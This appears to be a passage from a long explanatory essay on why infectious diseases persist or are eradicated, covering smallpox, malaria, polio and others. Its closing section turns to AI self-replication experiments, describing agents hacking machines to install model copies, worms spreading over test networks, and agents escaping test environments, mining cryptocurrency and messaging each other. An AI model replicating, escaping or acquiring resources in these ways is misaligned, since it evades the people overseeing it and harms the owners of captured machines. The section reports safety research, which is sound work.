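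Tuberculosis is therefore endemic worldwide, but it would persist residually even if transmission stopped. WHO estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill in 2024 and 1.23 million died, more deaths than from any other single infectious agent. The number of new cases per person fell by about 12% between 2015 and 2024, and at that pace the rate would take nearly 50 years to halve. WHO's goal is a 90% reduction by 2035. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* describes abrupt cuts in 2025 to international funding for tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria programmes, which make that goal even less likely to be met.

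### COVID-19 and fading immunity

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, while the virus was still spreading worldwide. The disease had become less deadly because most people had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections. In the United States it killed more than 400,000 people in 2021, and the CDC estimates that it killed tens of thousands in the year to September 2025.

Immunity to COVID-19 protects well against severe illness but only briefly against catching the virus again. Researchers in Qatar found that before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, a past infection gave lasting protection of around 80% against reinfection. After Omicron appeared, the protection was strong for only a few months and had almost vanished within a year. Antibodies decline, and the virus also changes in ways that help it evade the remaining antibodies.

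The formula for measles in a steady state shows how much this matters. The duration of immunity, L, now takes the place of the human lifespan:

infected share = (1 − 1/R0) × D/(D + L)

Here D is how long an infection lasts. Suppose the COVID-19 virus has an R0 of 3, an infection lasts 8 days and immunity lasts a year. On average, about 4,300 people in a city of 300,000 would be infected at any time. For measles, the average would be about 88, even though its R0 is far higher. Chance can easily end all 88 infections but is very unlikely to end all 4,300, so the COVID-19 virus can persist in much smaller populations than measles can. The model leaves out seasons and new variants, which make the real numbers rise and fall.

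The virus also infects animals, including white-tailed deer in North America, so even a vaccine that stopped all transmission between people might not get rid of it permanently.

### Why SARS disappeared

SARS, caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, shows that a new human disease does not have to become endemic. It emerged in southern China in late 2002 and spread to nearly 30 countries. WHO issued a global alert in March 2003 and declared the outbreak over on 5 July, after 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Health workers had no vaccine or effective drug, but they stopped SARS by isolating patients and tracing and quarantining their contacts.

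Christophe Fraser and colleagues at Imperial College London explained in 2004 why this could work. They used θ for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. If every patient went into perfect isolation as soon as symptoms began, only that share would remain:

R = R0 × θ

SARS had an R0 of about 3, and Fraser and colleagues put θ at no more than 11%, so perfect isolation of people with symptoms would have brought R down to 0.33 or less. Early estimates for COVID-19 put θ at around 40%, which with the same R0 gives an R of 1.2. Isolation could therefore slow COVID-19 but not stop it without other measures.

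Isolation in 2003 was far from perfect, but SARS patients shed the most virus around the tenth day of illness, so isolating them a few days late still prevented most transmission. Most patients were also ill enough to go to hospital. The disease spread in hospitals at first, and about a fifth of all patients were health workers, so better infection control in a limited number of buildings had a large effect.

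The small number of cases also mattered, because investigators could trace the contacts of a few thousand patients over several months but could not have kept up with thousands of new patients a day. The virus might have been much harder to stop if it had been discovered a few months later.

SARS did return briefly. Four people in southern China caught it in the winter of 2003–04, probably from animals, and laboratory workers became infected in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections led to a small outbreak with one death. Health workers contained the disease each time, and there have been no known cases since 2004. Its natural source remains, however, because related viruses still live in bats.

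### When control fails because it succeeded

As a disease becomes rarer, each remaining case takes more work to find. Guinea worm programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible infections in 2025, nearly all within 24 hours. That is about 1,400 reports for every infected person or animal, and 100,000 for every human case.

The same arithmetic applied to the malaria programme of 1955. Nájera and colleagues write that nobody then had a clear idea of how to find the last cases. WHO's guidelines let a country stop blanket spraying once it had fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people (later 0.1), provided it tested at least 10% of the population in malarious areas. In a district of a million people, that means 100,000 blood tests a year. The tests would find about one case for every 200 people tested at the first threshold, and one for every 1,000 at the second. It would be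 hard to persuade a health ministry with other urgent problems to keep paying for this, and hard for laboratory workers to stay alert.

If spending on control stops because a disease has become rare, the disease can return to its old level, since R0 hasn't changed. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) examined 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 91% of them at least partly to a weakened control programme, and 32% to drug or insecticide resistance.

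In some countries, malaria control weakened because it had succeeded. Foreign aid to Thailand was phased out in 1970, after the share of blood samples with malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share had risen to 8%. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s because the disease no longer seemed a problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In Mauritius, officials relaxed testing and mosquito control after the country was certified malaria-free.

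India's case is more ambiguous. American aid had supplied DDT for a programme that helped reduce malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year early in the 20th century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the aid ended, India couldn't make or buy enough insecticide, and cases reached 6 million in 1976. In Ethiopia and Indonesia, aid stopped amid political upheaval, and in Tajikistan, war disrupted control. These programmes had made progress, but that isn't why they collapsed.

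The 91% figure also calls for some caution. Only 45 of the 273 explanations that Cohen and colleagues collected were based on detailed analysis, though most of those 45 also cited weaker programmes. Because the review covers only places where malaria came back, it can't show how often countries cut their programmes without a resurgence.

Polio fits the idea less well. Donors spent around $1 billion a year for most of the past two decades, even in years with fewer than 50 wild cases. The virus survived because vaccinators couldn't reach some children, most infections caused no symptoms, and the oral vaccine started new outbreaks. The 2016 vaccine switch is perhaps the closest thing to failure through success, since it removed protection against type 2 because the wild strain had disappeared, and children turned out to need that protection. Attention may now be fading as well. The eradication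 programme planned to cut its budget by 40% in 2026, mainly because donor governments had reduced foreign aid generally.

### The case against aiming for zero

Critics of eradication goals argue that the money spent on the last few cases would save more lives elsewhere. At $1 billion a year, the polio programme spent nearly $20 million for each wild case in 2025. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, yet the budget for fighting it was only about four times as large. In 2006 Isao Arita, who led the final phase of smallpox eradication, and two colleagues argued that the world should settle for controlling polio.

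A failed campaign can also do lasting damage. After 1969, UNICEF and other agencies moved their money from malaria to general health programmes. Research had already shrunk, because a disease that seemed about to vanish attracted few young scientists. According to Aceprensa, when WHO experts reviewed the prospects again in 2019, they concluded that malaria would not be eradicated in the foreseeable future and warned that the first failure had led to "a sense of defeat".

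Defenders of polio eradication reply that dividing the budget by the remaining cases is misleading, because the spending keeps that number low. They say the budget should be compared with the cases that would occur without it. In 2007, Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens modelled a 20-year period and found that control would either cost more than eradication or allow many more children to become paralysed. They also warned that wavering commitment would increase both costs and cases.

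That reply is a strong argument against abandoning vaccination but a weaker one for pursuing eradication. The savings come only after eradication succeeds, and nearly 20 years later the wild virus is still circulating. Each year of delay adds to the cost, and the chance of success depends on access to a few districts, which money alone can't secure.

Settling for control doesn't keep attention from fading either. Some of the programmes that lost funding in Cohen and colleagues' review were control efforts with no eradication deadline. An ambitious goal may attract donors who would never fund permanent maintenance. Much of the harm in the malaria campaign came from its design, which promised an end within about eight years and had no good plan for places where spraying failed. Sri Lanka went back to controlling malaria after its epidemic, continued through later resurgences and a civil war,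 and had its last locally acquired case in 2012.

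## Why did eradication work for smallpox?

The smallpox virus had none of the means of survival that sustain polio, Guinea worm and tuberculosis. But that had been true for centuries, and a vaccine had existed since 1796, when the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infecting people with cowpox protected them from smallpox. The disease still killed 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The virus's biology made eradication possible, but achieving it also required a change of method.

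Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) give the fullest account in *Smallpox and its eradication*. Although two of the five, Henderson and Arita, led the campaign in turn, the book describes frankly how often it nearly failed.

### The biology that helped

Smallpox infected only people and had no long-term carriers. Patients died or recovered within about a month, and survivors were nearly always immune for life. The virus could therefore persist only by spreading to a new person every two or three weeks.

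Almost everyone who could pass on smallpox had a rash that villagers recognised. Some people had infections without symptoms, but they didn't transmit the virus. In their 2004 analysis of why isolation stopped SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated that at most 20% of smallpox transmission happened before or without symptoms. The usual estimates of R0 for smallpox are between 3.5 and 6. With an R0 of 5, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would reduce R to 1 or less.

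Smallpox also spread slowly enough that a vaccination team arriving weeks late could still stop an outbreak. Symptoms usually began 10 to 14 days after infection, and the disease spread mostly between people who lived together or had close contact. Lane, who worked on the campaign for the CDC, writes that in an extended African family sharing one compound, six to eight weeks often passed between the first case and the last. Measles would have spread through the same compound much faster.

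Slow spread did have a drawback, because the virus took longer to run out of hosts. Lane notes that groups of only about 200 people often sustained it for six or more rounds of infection. In Ethiopia, it lasted among scattered desert nomads, although campaign staff had assumed that it couldn't.

The vaccine was unusually good. One dose gave strong protection for at least 10 to 20 years and left a scar, so anyone could check who had been vaccinated. Vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the illness. The freeze-dried form also survived heat. More than 95% of first vaccinations succeeded even with vaccine that had gone six to nine months without refrigeration, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of Fenner and colleagues' book. Manufacturers used several strains because WHO recommended no particular one, according to *Vaccinia Virus*.

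### Why mass vaccination fell short

The Soviet Union proposed a global eradication programme in 1958, and WHO's member states agreed to it the next year. The plan was to vaccinate 80% of each country's population within four or five years. Fenner and colleagues say this target had no scientific basis, although it is about the level needed to bring R down to 1 if R0 is 5, using the formula R = R0 × (1 − p).

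In 1964 a WHO committee raised the vaccination target to 100% of the population, because smallpox had persisted in parts of India where the number of vaccinations equalled at least 80% of the population. But vaccinators had often used weak vaccine and had repeatedly vaccinated the people who were easiest to reach. Far fewer than 80% of people were immune, so the Indian figures couldn't show whether 80% was enough.

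The programme also had very little money until 1967, when WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The disease was then endemic in 31 countries and territories with a combined population of more than a billion. Governments reported 131,776 cases that year, but field workers came to think that the official figures included only about one case in 100. Fenner and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in 1967 and 1.5 to 2 million died.

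Those countries fell into four zones: Brazil, Indonesia, sub-Saharan Africa, and a block of southern Asia from Afghanistan to what is now Bangladesh. The zones were far enough apart that one was unlikely to reinfect another. WHO gave priority to Brazil and Indonesia, the smaller zones, so that it could later move staff and money to the harder ones.

The new plan combined mass vaccination with surveillance and containment. Surveillance meant finding cases and tracing where they came from. Containment meant isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. The effect of adding it can be written as:

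R = R0 × (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Here p is again the immune share of the population, and c is the share of the remaining transmission that containment prevents. Suppose R0 is 5 and half the population is immune. Without containment, R is 2.5 and the disease spreads. If containment prevents 70% of the remaining transmission, R is 0.75 and the disease dies out, even though vaccination coverage is far below 80%.

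### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–67

In December 1966 a missionary in eastern Nigeria told William Foege, a doctor working for the CDC, about smallpox in a nearby village. Foege's team was still waiting for its vehicles and most of its supplies, so it borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along the roads around it. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries then used a radio network to report two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and the team stopped each within three weeks.

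There were no more outbreaks in the area, although the team had expected many because few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since 1950. The team set up weekly radio reports from clinics and concentrated on the places that had cases, mostly near the region's northern border. By the end of June 1967 transmission seemed to have stopped. The team had vaccinated 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6%.

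That figure somewhat overstates the effect of containment. *Western and Central Africa*, the chapter on these events, says that earlier outbreaks had usually begun at the northern border and moved south. Smallpox was therefore probably not endemic in most of eastern Nigeria, but kept being reintroduced from the north. The team also ran ordinary mass vaccination campaigns in the worst-affected places, including around Enugu, the regional capital. Still, the Nigerian outbreaks were strong evidence against the widespread belief among doctors that smallpox spread too fast to be contained in a poorly vaccinated population.

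In June 1968 Foege proposed putting containment first in the eight countries in the region where smallpox was still endemic. The best time to start was September and October, when cases reached their seasonal low and teams could deal with every outbreak before the dry season, when the disease spread faster. Surveillance teams found only 5% of known cases in the first half of 1968, but well over half from October to December. The region's last known case was in May 1970.

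It is hard to say how much of this success was due to containment. Reported cases had already fallen by 43% in early 1968, before the change of strategy, and teams vaccinated another 33 million people in 1969. Fenner and colleagues think that mass vaccination alone would probably have eliminated smallpox from South America and most of Africa, but not from Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

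### Searching India

By late 1973 only Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had endemic smallpox. Containment as practised in Africa wasn't enough in India, where people lived close together and travelled widely. Another state was the source of 18% of the Indian outbreaks that investigators traced in 1974 and 1975. Local health workers also hid cases from their superiors in many instances.

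India and WHO sent health workers to every village in the worst-affected states in week-long searches. The first search, in October 1973, found more than 10,000 cases, many times the number expected. Supervisors reported that workers had covered 90% of villages, but an independent check found they had covered fewer than half. After that, separate teams checked a sample of places after every search and ordered another search wherever coverage was poor.

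The following spring, smallpox spread rapidly. Strikes stopped trains and planes, fuel was short, and an epidemic in an industrial city spread to hundreds of distant villages. In May 1974 India recorded nearly 50,000 cases. According to *Small-pox Epidemic* (1974), the health minister told parliament in July that the state of Bihar accounted for 65% of the cases in the first half of the year. Mahendra Dutta, who worked on the campaign, recalled in a Global Health Chronicles interview that one week's search in Bihar had found over 8,500 new outbreaks. India had 188,000 cases and 31,000 deaths that year, according to The Caravan.

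Some of the increase came from better detection, but much of it was real. The campaign responded with stricter containment, which *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes. Workers numbered every house in an infected village and listed the residents before they began vaccinating, so that fewer people could hide. They nailed shut all but one of the doors to the patient's house and hired four guards, who worked in pairs around the clock and vaccinated every visitor. If a supervisor found the door unguarded even once, all four lost their pay. A vaccinator stayed in the village for four weeks (later six) after the last case. Other teams searched every house within 8 to 10 kilometres.

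More than 120,000 people took part in each national search. The campaign also paid people to report cases. Most states offered 50 rupees at the start of 1974, when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less, and the reward rose as cases became rarer. Health workers at first kept quiet about the reward because they wanted it themselves, so the campaign added a second reward for the worker who investigated the report.

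Asia had 8,086 active smallpox outbreaks in June 1974 and 517 at the end of the year. Part of the drop was seasonal, because smallpox always declined during the monsoon, but this time it didn't rebound in India. The country's last case was in May 1975. Bangladesh took longer because floods and famine had displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and outbreaks there rose from 78 to 1,280 in under seven months. Its last case, in October 1975, was the world's last natural case of variola major, the severe form of smallpox.

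### The last case and the proof

The only smallpox left was variola minor, a milder form that kills about 1% of patients. It was harder to contain because many patients felt well enough to work and travel and saw no reason to isolate. Campaign staff contained Ethiopia's last known outbreak in August 1976, and for seven weeks nobody reported a case anywhere in the world.

Then Somalia announced a few cases in its capital and said they had come from abroad. The authorities knew of many more and kept WHO staff from visiting patients' homes. An effective campaign took about six months to start, and by then the disease had spread across the south of the country. Searchers documented more than 3,000 cases before 26 October 1977, when Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital cook, developed the rash, from which he recovered.

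In August 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and infected two people. One of them, the medical photographer mentioned earlier, died. The year before, WHO's member states had asked most laboratories to destroy their stocks, and the accident made many governments take the request more seriously. By May 1980 only six laboratories still had the virus.

WHO also had to prove that smallpox was gone before countries would stop vaccinating. It sent international commissions to countries that had recently had the disease, after at least two years without a case. Commission members, some of them known sceptics, could go anywhere and question anyone. They looked for pockmarks on young children, which would reveal a recent outbreak.

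Two years was a reasonable wait for a disease this visible. A chain of infection lasting two years would need about 50 cases. Even if health workers had only a 10% chance of noticing each one, they would miss all 50 about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). This assumes that the chance of noticing each case is independent of the others, which isn't true where a government hides cases, as Somalia's did. So WHO also offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case. Investigators followed up about 50 rumours a year in 1978 and 1979 and found no smallpox. WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

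The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979. The affected countries paid about two-thirds of this, and international aid covered the remaining $100 million or so. The United States had no smallpox, but it spent about $150 million in 1968 alone on keeping the disease out. Rich countries could therefore save money by paying for eradication elsewhere. This is much less true of diseases that rarely threaten them, such as malaria.

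### The criteria for eradication

Several groups have since tried to define what makes a disease eradicable. The International Task Force for Disease Eradication, which the Carter Center set up in 1988, considers scientific feasibility and political will, as *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* explains. The 1997 Dahlem Workshop emphasised three points, according to *Carrion's disease*: an effective intervention, sensitive diagnostic tools, and no other vertebrate host. Smallpox does well on the combined list, though not perfectly:

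| Criterion | Smallpox in 1967 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: people are the only host | No animal host and no long-term carriers | Met |
| Technical: an effective and practical intervention | One dose of a cheap vaccine that survived heat | Met |
| Technical: cases are easy to detect | A distinctive rash, though people sometimes confused it with chickenpox | Mostly met |
| Technical: elimination has worked somewhere | The Soviet Union by 1936, all industrialised countries by the 1950s | Met |
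| Social: people fear the disease and cooperate | Widespread fear of variola major, less concern about variola minor, some refusal of vaccination | Mostly met |
| Political: the benefits justify the cost | Large savings for rich and poor countries | Met |
| Political: governments stay committed | A unanimous vote in 1959, but WHO's 1967 budget for the campaign barely passed | Partly met |

Political support for smallpox eradication was surprisingly weak. Fenner and colleagues write in their closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, that most governments and agencies lost interest after five or six years, even though smallpox was the easiest target available. In several countries the campaign succeeded narrowly and partly by luck. In Bangladesh, for example, officials feared a civil war after the president was assassinated in August 1975, but none followed.

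Smallpox's high score is weak evidence that the criteria predict success, because experts drew them up after smallpox was eradicated and with its example in mind. A better test is whether other diseases that meet the criteria disappear. *Carrion's disease* argues that the bacterial infection of that name, found mainly in Peru, meets all three of the main Dahlem criteria, yet it has no vaccine. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* finds that the HPV strains covered by vaccines meet the biological and technical criteria, but they remain common. The criteria seem more useful for ruling diseases out than for predicting which will disappear.

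### Rinderpest and yaws

Smallpox and rinderpest are the only two infectious diseases that have been eradicated, although WHO describes smallpox as the only one. Rinderpest was a viral disease of cattle that could kill most of a herd. International agencies declared it eradicated in 2011, ten years after the last known outbreak, in Kenya.

Rinderpest had much in common with smallpox. Animals that recovered were immune for life, there were no long-term carriers, and one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Buffalo and other wild animals could catch it, but the virus died out among them once cattle stopped reinfecting them. An African campaign almost eliminated the disease in the 1960s and 1970s, but countries then cut back on vaccination and it spread again from a few remaining pockets. A later campaign used a vaccine that lasted about a month without refrigeration, so herders and local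 animal health workers could carry it on foot into areas that government vets couldn't reach. The herders and health workers also searched for outbreaks, much as the smallpox teams had.

Yaws seemed at least as promising a candidate for eradication. It is a bacterial infection that causes skin sores and can deform bones, mostly in poor children in the tropics. One injection of penicillin cures it. In parts of Nigeria in the 1950s, treating more than 90% of the population greatly reduced yaws within 12 months, according to *Eradication of Yaws*. Campaigns in 46 countries cut cases worldwide from roughly 50 million to 2.5 million by 1964.

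But many people infected with yaws have no symptoms for years and then develop infectious sores, so treating only those with visible disease leaves a source of new infections. In Indonesia, where teams treated patients selectively, yaws took two to three years to fall as far as it had in one year in Nigeria. Finding the remaining infections everywhere would have taken repeated visits to remote villages, and governments lost interest as cases fell. By the 1980s yaws was increasing again in much of Africa and parts of Asia.

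A second attempt to eradicate yaws began in 2012, after researchers in Papua New Guinea showed that a single oral dose of the antibiotic azithromycin worked as well as the injection. They then treated most people on one island. Active yaws fell from 1.8% of the population to 0.1% in 18 months but had risen to 0.4% two years later, and a few cases were resistant to the drug. WHO missed its 2020 eradication target and set a new one for 2030. Researchers have also found the yaws bacterium in wild African monkeys and apes, although nobody has shown that people catch it from them.

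Penicillin was a cheap, effective cure for yaws, but yaws infections were harder to see than smallpox. A vaccine might have made up for this by protecting people even from infections nobody had found, but people cured with penicillin could catch yaws again.

### What eradication left behind

Countries stopped vaccinating once smallpox was gone. Most people born since about 1980 have not had the vaccine, and this age group is now roughly two-thirds of the world's population. If smallpox returned with an R0 of 5, R would be about 3.3 even if everyone older were still fully immune, and their immunity has probably weakened. Health workers would have better tools than in 1967, including large vaccine reserves and antiviral drugs, but the population would have far less immunity than most of the countries where the campaign succeeded.

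The end of smallpox vaccination also helped a related virus. In 1970, doctors looking for smallpox in Africa discovered that people could catch monkeypox, now called mpox, which usually came from animals and rarely spread far between people. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox. In one part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the rate of human cases rose about twentyfold between the 1980s and 2006–07, and vaccinated people had about a fifth the risk of unvaccinated people. In 2022 mpox spread to more than 100 countries, mainly through sexual contact between men, and a different strain led WHO to declare another emergency in 2024. Mpox has spread partly because immunity faded, and partly because the virus reached new social networks and adapted to spreading between people.

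The smallpox virus still exists in two places, the CDC in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia. In 1996 WHO's member states agreed to destroy these stocks by 1999, but they missed that date, as *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes, and have put off the decision ever since. Supporters of keeping the virus want it for testing drugs and vaccines. Opponents point to accidents such as the one in Birmingham. No one can be sure that these are the only stocks. In 2014 workers clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which still held live virus.

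Even destroying every vial of smallpox virus would no longer rule out its return. In 2017 the public learned that a University of Alberta team led by the virologist David Evans had made live horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, from pieces of DNA bought from a company. The work cost about $100,000. The team wanted to develop a safer vaccine, but critics said it had shown that someone could recreate smallpox. The smallpox genome is slightly shorter than horsepox's, and its sequence has been public since the 1990s.

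Recreating smallpox would still take considerable skill. WHO's rules forbid laboratories other than the two in Atlanta and Koltsovo to hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and many companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, though these checks are largely voluntary. The campaign ended transmission by removing the virus from every infected person, but this had no effect on the information needed to start it again. That information is now in databases around the world, and nobody can delete every copy.

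The same is true of rinderpest. In 2019 the Pirbright Institute in England destroyed more than 3,000 samples of the virus after recording their genetic sequences so that scientists could keep studying them. The rinderpest genome is less than a tenth as long as horsepox's, and researchers produced live rinderpest virus from a DNA copy of its genome in the 1990s.

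## Can AI systems already keep a population of copies going?

Nobody has publicly reported a rogue AI population, meaning a set of AI systems that run, obtain resources and copy themselves with no human in charge. To keep one going, AI systems would have to copy themselves onto new machines, spread from there to others, pay for or take enough computing power, and survive months of attempts to remove them. In experiments, AI systems have copied themselves and spread across machines that researchers had made easy to attack, and in some experiments the copies ran on captured hardware. No published experiment appears to have tested whether copies can survive for months while people try to remove them.

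An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. The harness is ordinary software that lets the model run commands and keep track of what it has done. A copy is useful only if both parts work on the new machine. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so copying one of those models would first require stealing its weights.

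### Copying onto a new machine

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that split self-replication into separate tasks. The seven models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example by renting it through cloud companies' websites. They were weakest at keeping access to the machines they had obtained and installing copies on them. None could do every part of the process, and the institute cautioned that even a model that passed every task might fail to combine them.

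Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole replication process in May 2026. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, install a working model there and start it with a copy of the agent's own harness and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the best results a year earlier were 6% for Anthropic's models and 0% for OpenAI's. Both companies have since released stronger models.

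But neither model copied its own weights. They installed versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the copies were less capable than the agent that made them. As the attacker, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen succeeded in 33% of attempts. An outbreak that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore continue at roughly Qwen's success rate from the second generation on.

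Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware is a large part of the difficulty. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study behind the October warning, tested this step separately. A small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that the hardware ranged from a small hobbyist computer to a powerful gaming graphics card, and that the small model was again installing a different model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself.

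That result matters for persistence because a replicator that can read an error message and try something else has more potential hosts than ordinary malware, which runs only on the kinds of device its makers built it for.

The smallest models are much less reliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. The model took up only 768 MB, but given a list of three devices to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one informal trial of a fairly old model. Still, a replicator has to get many steps right in a row, and if it gets each of 30 steps right 95% of the time, it completes all of them only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

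### Spreading from machine to machine

An outbreak needs copies that can make further copies. Palisade found that a successful copy could hack a new target and replicate itself there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that the research was described as the first known demonstration of its kind.

A success rate isn't a reproduction number, though. R also depends on how many suitable machines a copy can attack before someone removes it:

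R = machines attacked before removal × success rate

At Qwen's 33% success rate, a copy has to attack just over three machines for R to exceed 1. At 6%, it would have to attack about 17. Those figures apply to machines like Palisade's, which had a known kind of flaw and enough computing power to run the model. If only one real machine in a hundred were suitable, a copy with a 33% success rate would have to attack about 300.

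Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that Palisade set up no intrusion prevention and told every agent to hack and copy. The results therefore show what the models could do when asked, but not whether a model would start replicating unprompted. The site also describes a simulator in which Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as a theoretical maximum.

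*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) gives the best evidence so far on sustained spread. It describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine it finds. The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and put copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains ran to seven generations and the average was about five.

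The worm spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, so its population doubled roughly every day and a half, or faster at first if it later slowed down as it ran out of targets. The researchers had given the machines common real-world weaknesses, and the worm correctly identified about 31 of these per run. Most office networks presumably have fewer machines this easy to enter. On the other hand, the worm made no attempt to hide, because the researchers chose not to give it that ability.

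Unlike Conficker, which ran short of vulnerable machines, this worm can find new kinds of host. While running, it read public security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended. Such a worm doesn't run out of hosts when owners fix the flaws it started with, as long as new flaws keep appearing and some owners are slow to install updates.

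The result also depended on a good harness. Small models lose track of long tasks and lack specialised knowledge, so Guan and colleagues built software that divides the work into short stages and supplies the missing information. They argue that earlier studies underestimated small models by testing them without this kind of help.

Zhou and Freeman tested spread on cheaper hardware. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials. In the other trial, it got one onto seven, according to 量子位. Smaller models completed many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

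Several features made the experiment easier than a real attack. According to Reuters, Anthropic had removed some security steps, and the target machines let anyone in without a password. Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and write, as quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" because Anthropic's own software launched the programs and their instructions told them to spread.

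His point about instructions matters if the fear is that a model will start replicating on its own initiative, but it matters less for persistence, because a person could write the software and give the order. Conficker's makers did both, and the worm has outlasted their involvement by 17 years.

Critics also raise a more serious objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, and small models couldn't yet complete the process themselves. If the controlling model runs on one server, shutting down that server stops the spread. Anthropic's claim that such a replicator would have no central off switch therefore depends on a forecast about small models.

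Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They also found that small models did better when earlier copies left them notes. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, that improvement would raise an R of 0.6 to about 1.1, so an outbreak that was dying out could begin to grow.

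### Finding enough computing power

A language model needs far more computing capacity than Conficker did, which limits where copies can run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this makes an AI takeover of the internet unlikely any time soon. He argues that the most capable models need huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host them (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Associated Press).

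That is a good argument about the largest models, but a population could consist of smaller ones. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent prompts to the captured GPUs and acted on the output. The attacker paid nothing for the extra computing power, and no AI company could cut the worm off by closing an account.

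The researchers conclude that the worm has no single point of control. But machines with GPUs serve as hubs, because every copy on a weak machine depends on a GPU somewhere else. Defenders who found and cleaned the GPU machines first would presumably also disable many other copies.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could run without such machines. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 between them, because no single box had enough memory. The researchers installed it themselves. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 1,000 English words an hour.

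This slowness largely explains why Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to take days to double. If a copy had to produce 100,000 tokens to establish the next one, it would need three days.

Splitting a model also makes each copy fragile. If every box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). A replicator could keep spare boxes for each part of the model, but it would then need more boxes. The boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real copy would usually have to connect boxes in different homes, which would probably make it even slower.

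The total computing power would be modest even if the replicator spread widely. Kimwolf, the TV-box botnet, had about two million devices, enough for some 133,000 copies at 15 boxes each. 量子位 reports that Anthropic's researchers estimate that such a network would have about the same combined output as 40 H100s, a type of GPU that AI companies buy by the thousand.

Copies could also rent computing power. The models tested in RepliBench could already navigate rental companies' websites in 2025. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told Ortutay that an agent might move to a cloud provider and pay for its own computing, or run on an account whose owner hadn't noticed it. There is some evidence that agents will look for income without being asked. According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba said in a December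 2025 study that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But none of the four replication studies tested whether agents could cover the bills of a growing population every month, which is much harder than earning some money once.

### Escapes from test environments

Several AI systems reached the real internet in 2026 when they should have stayed inside a test. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to exchange messages with one another.

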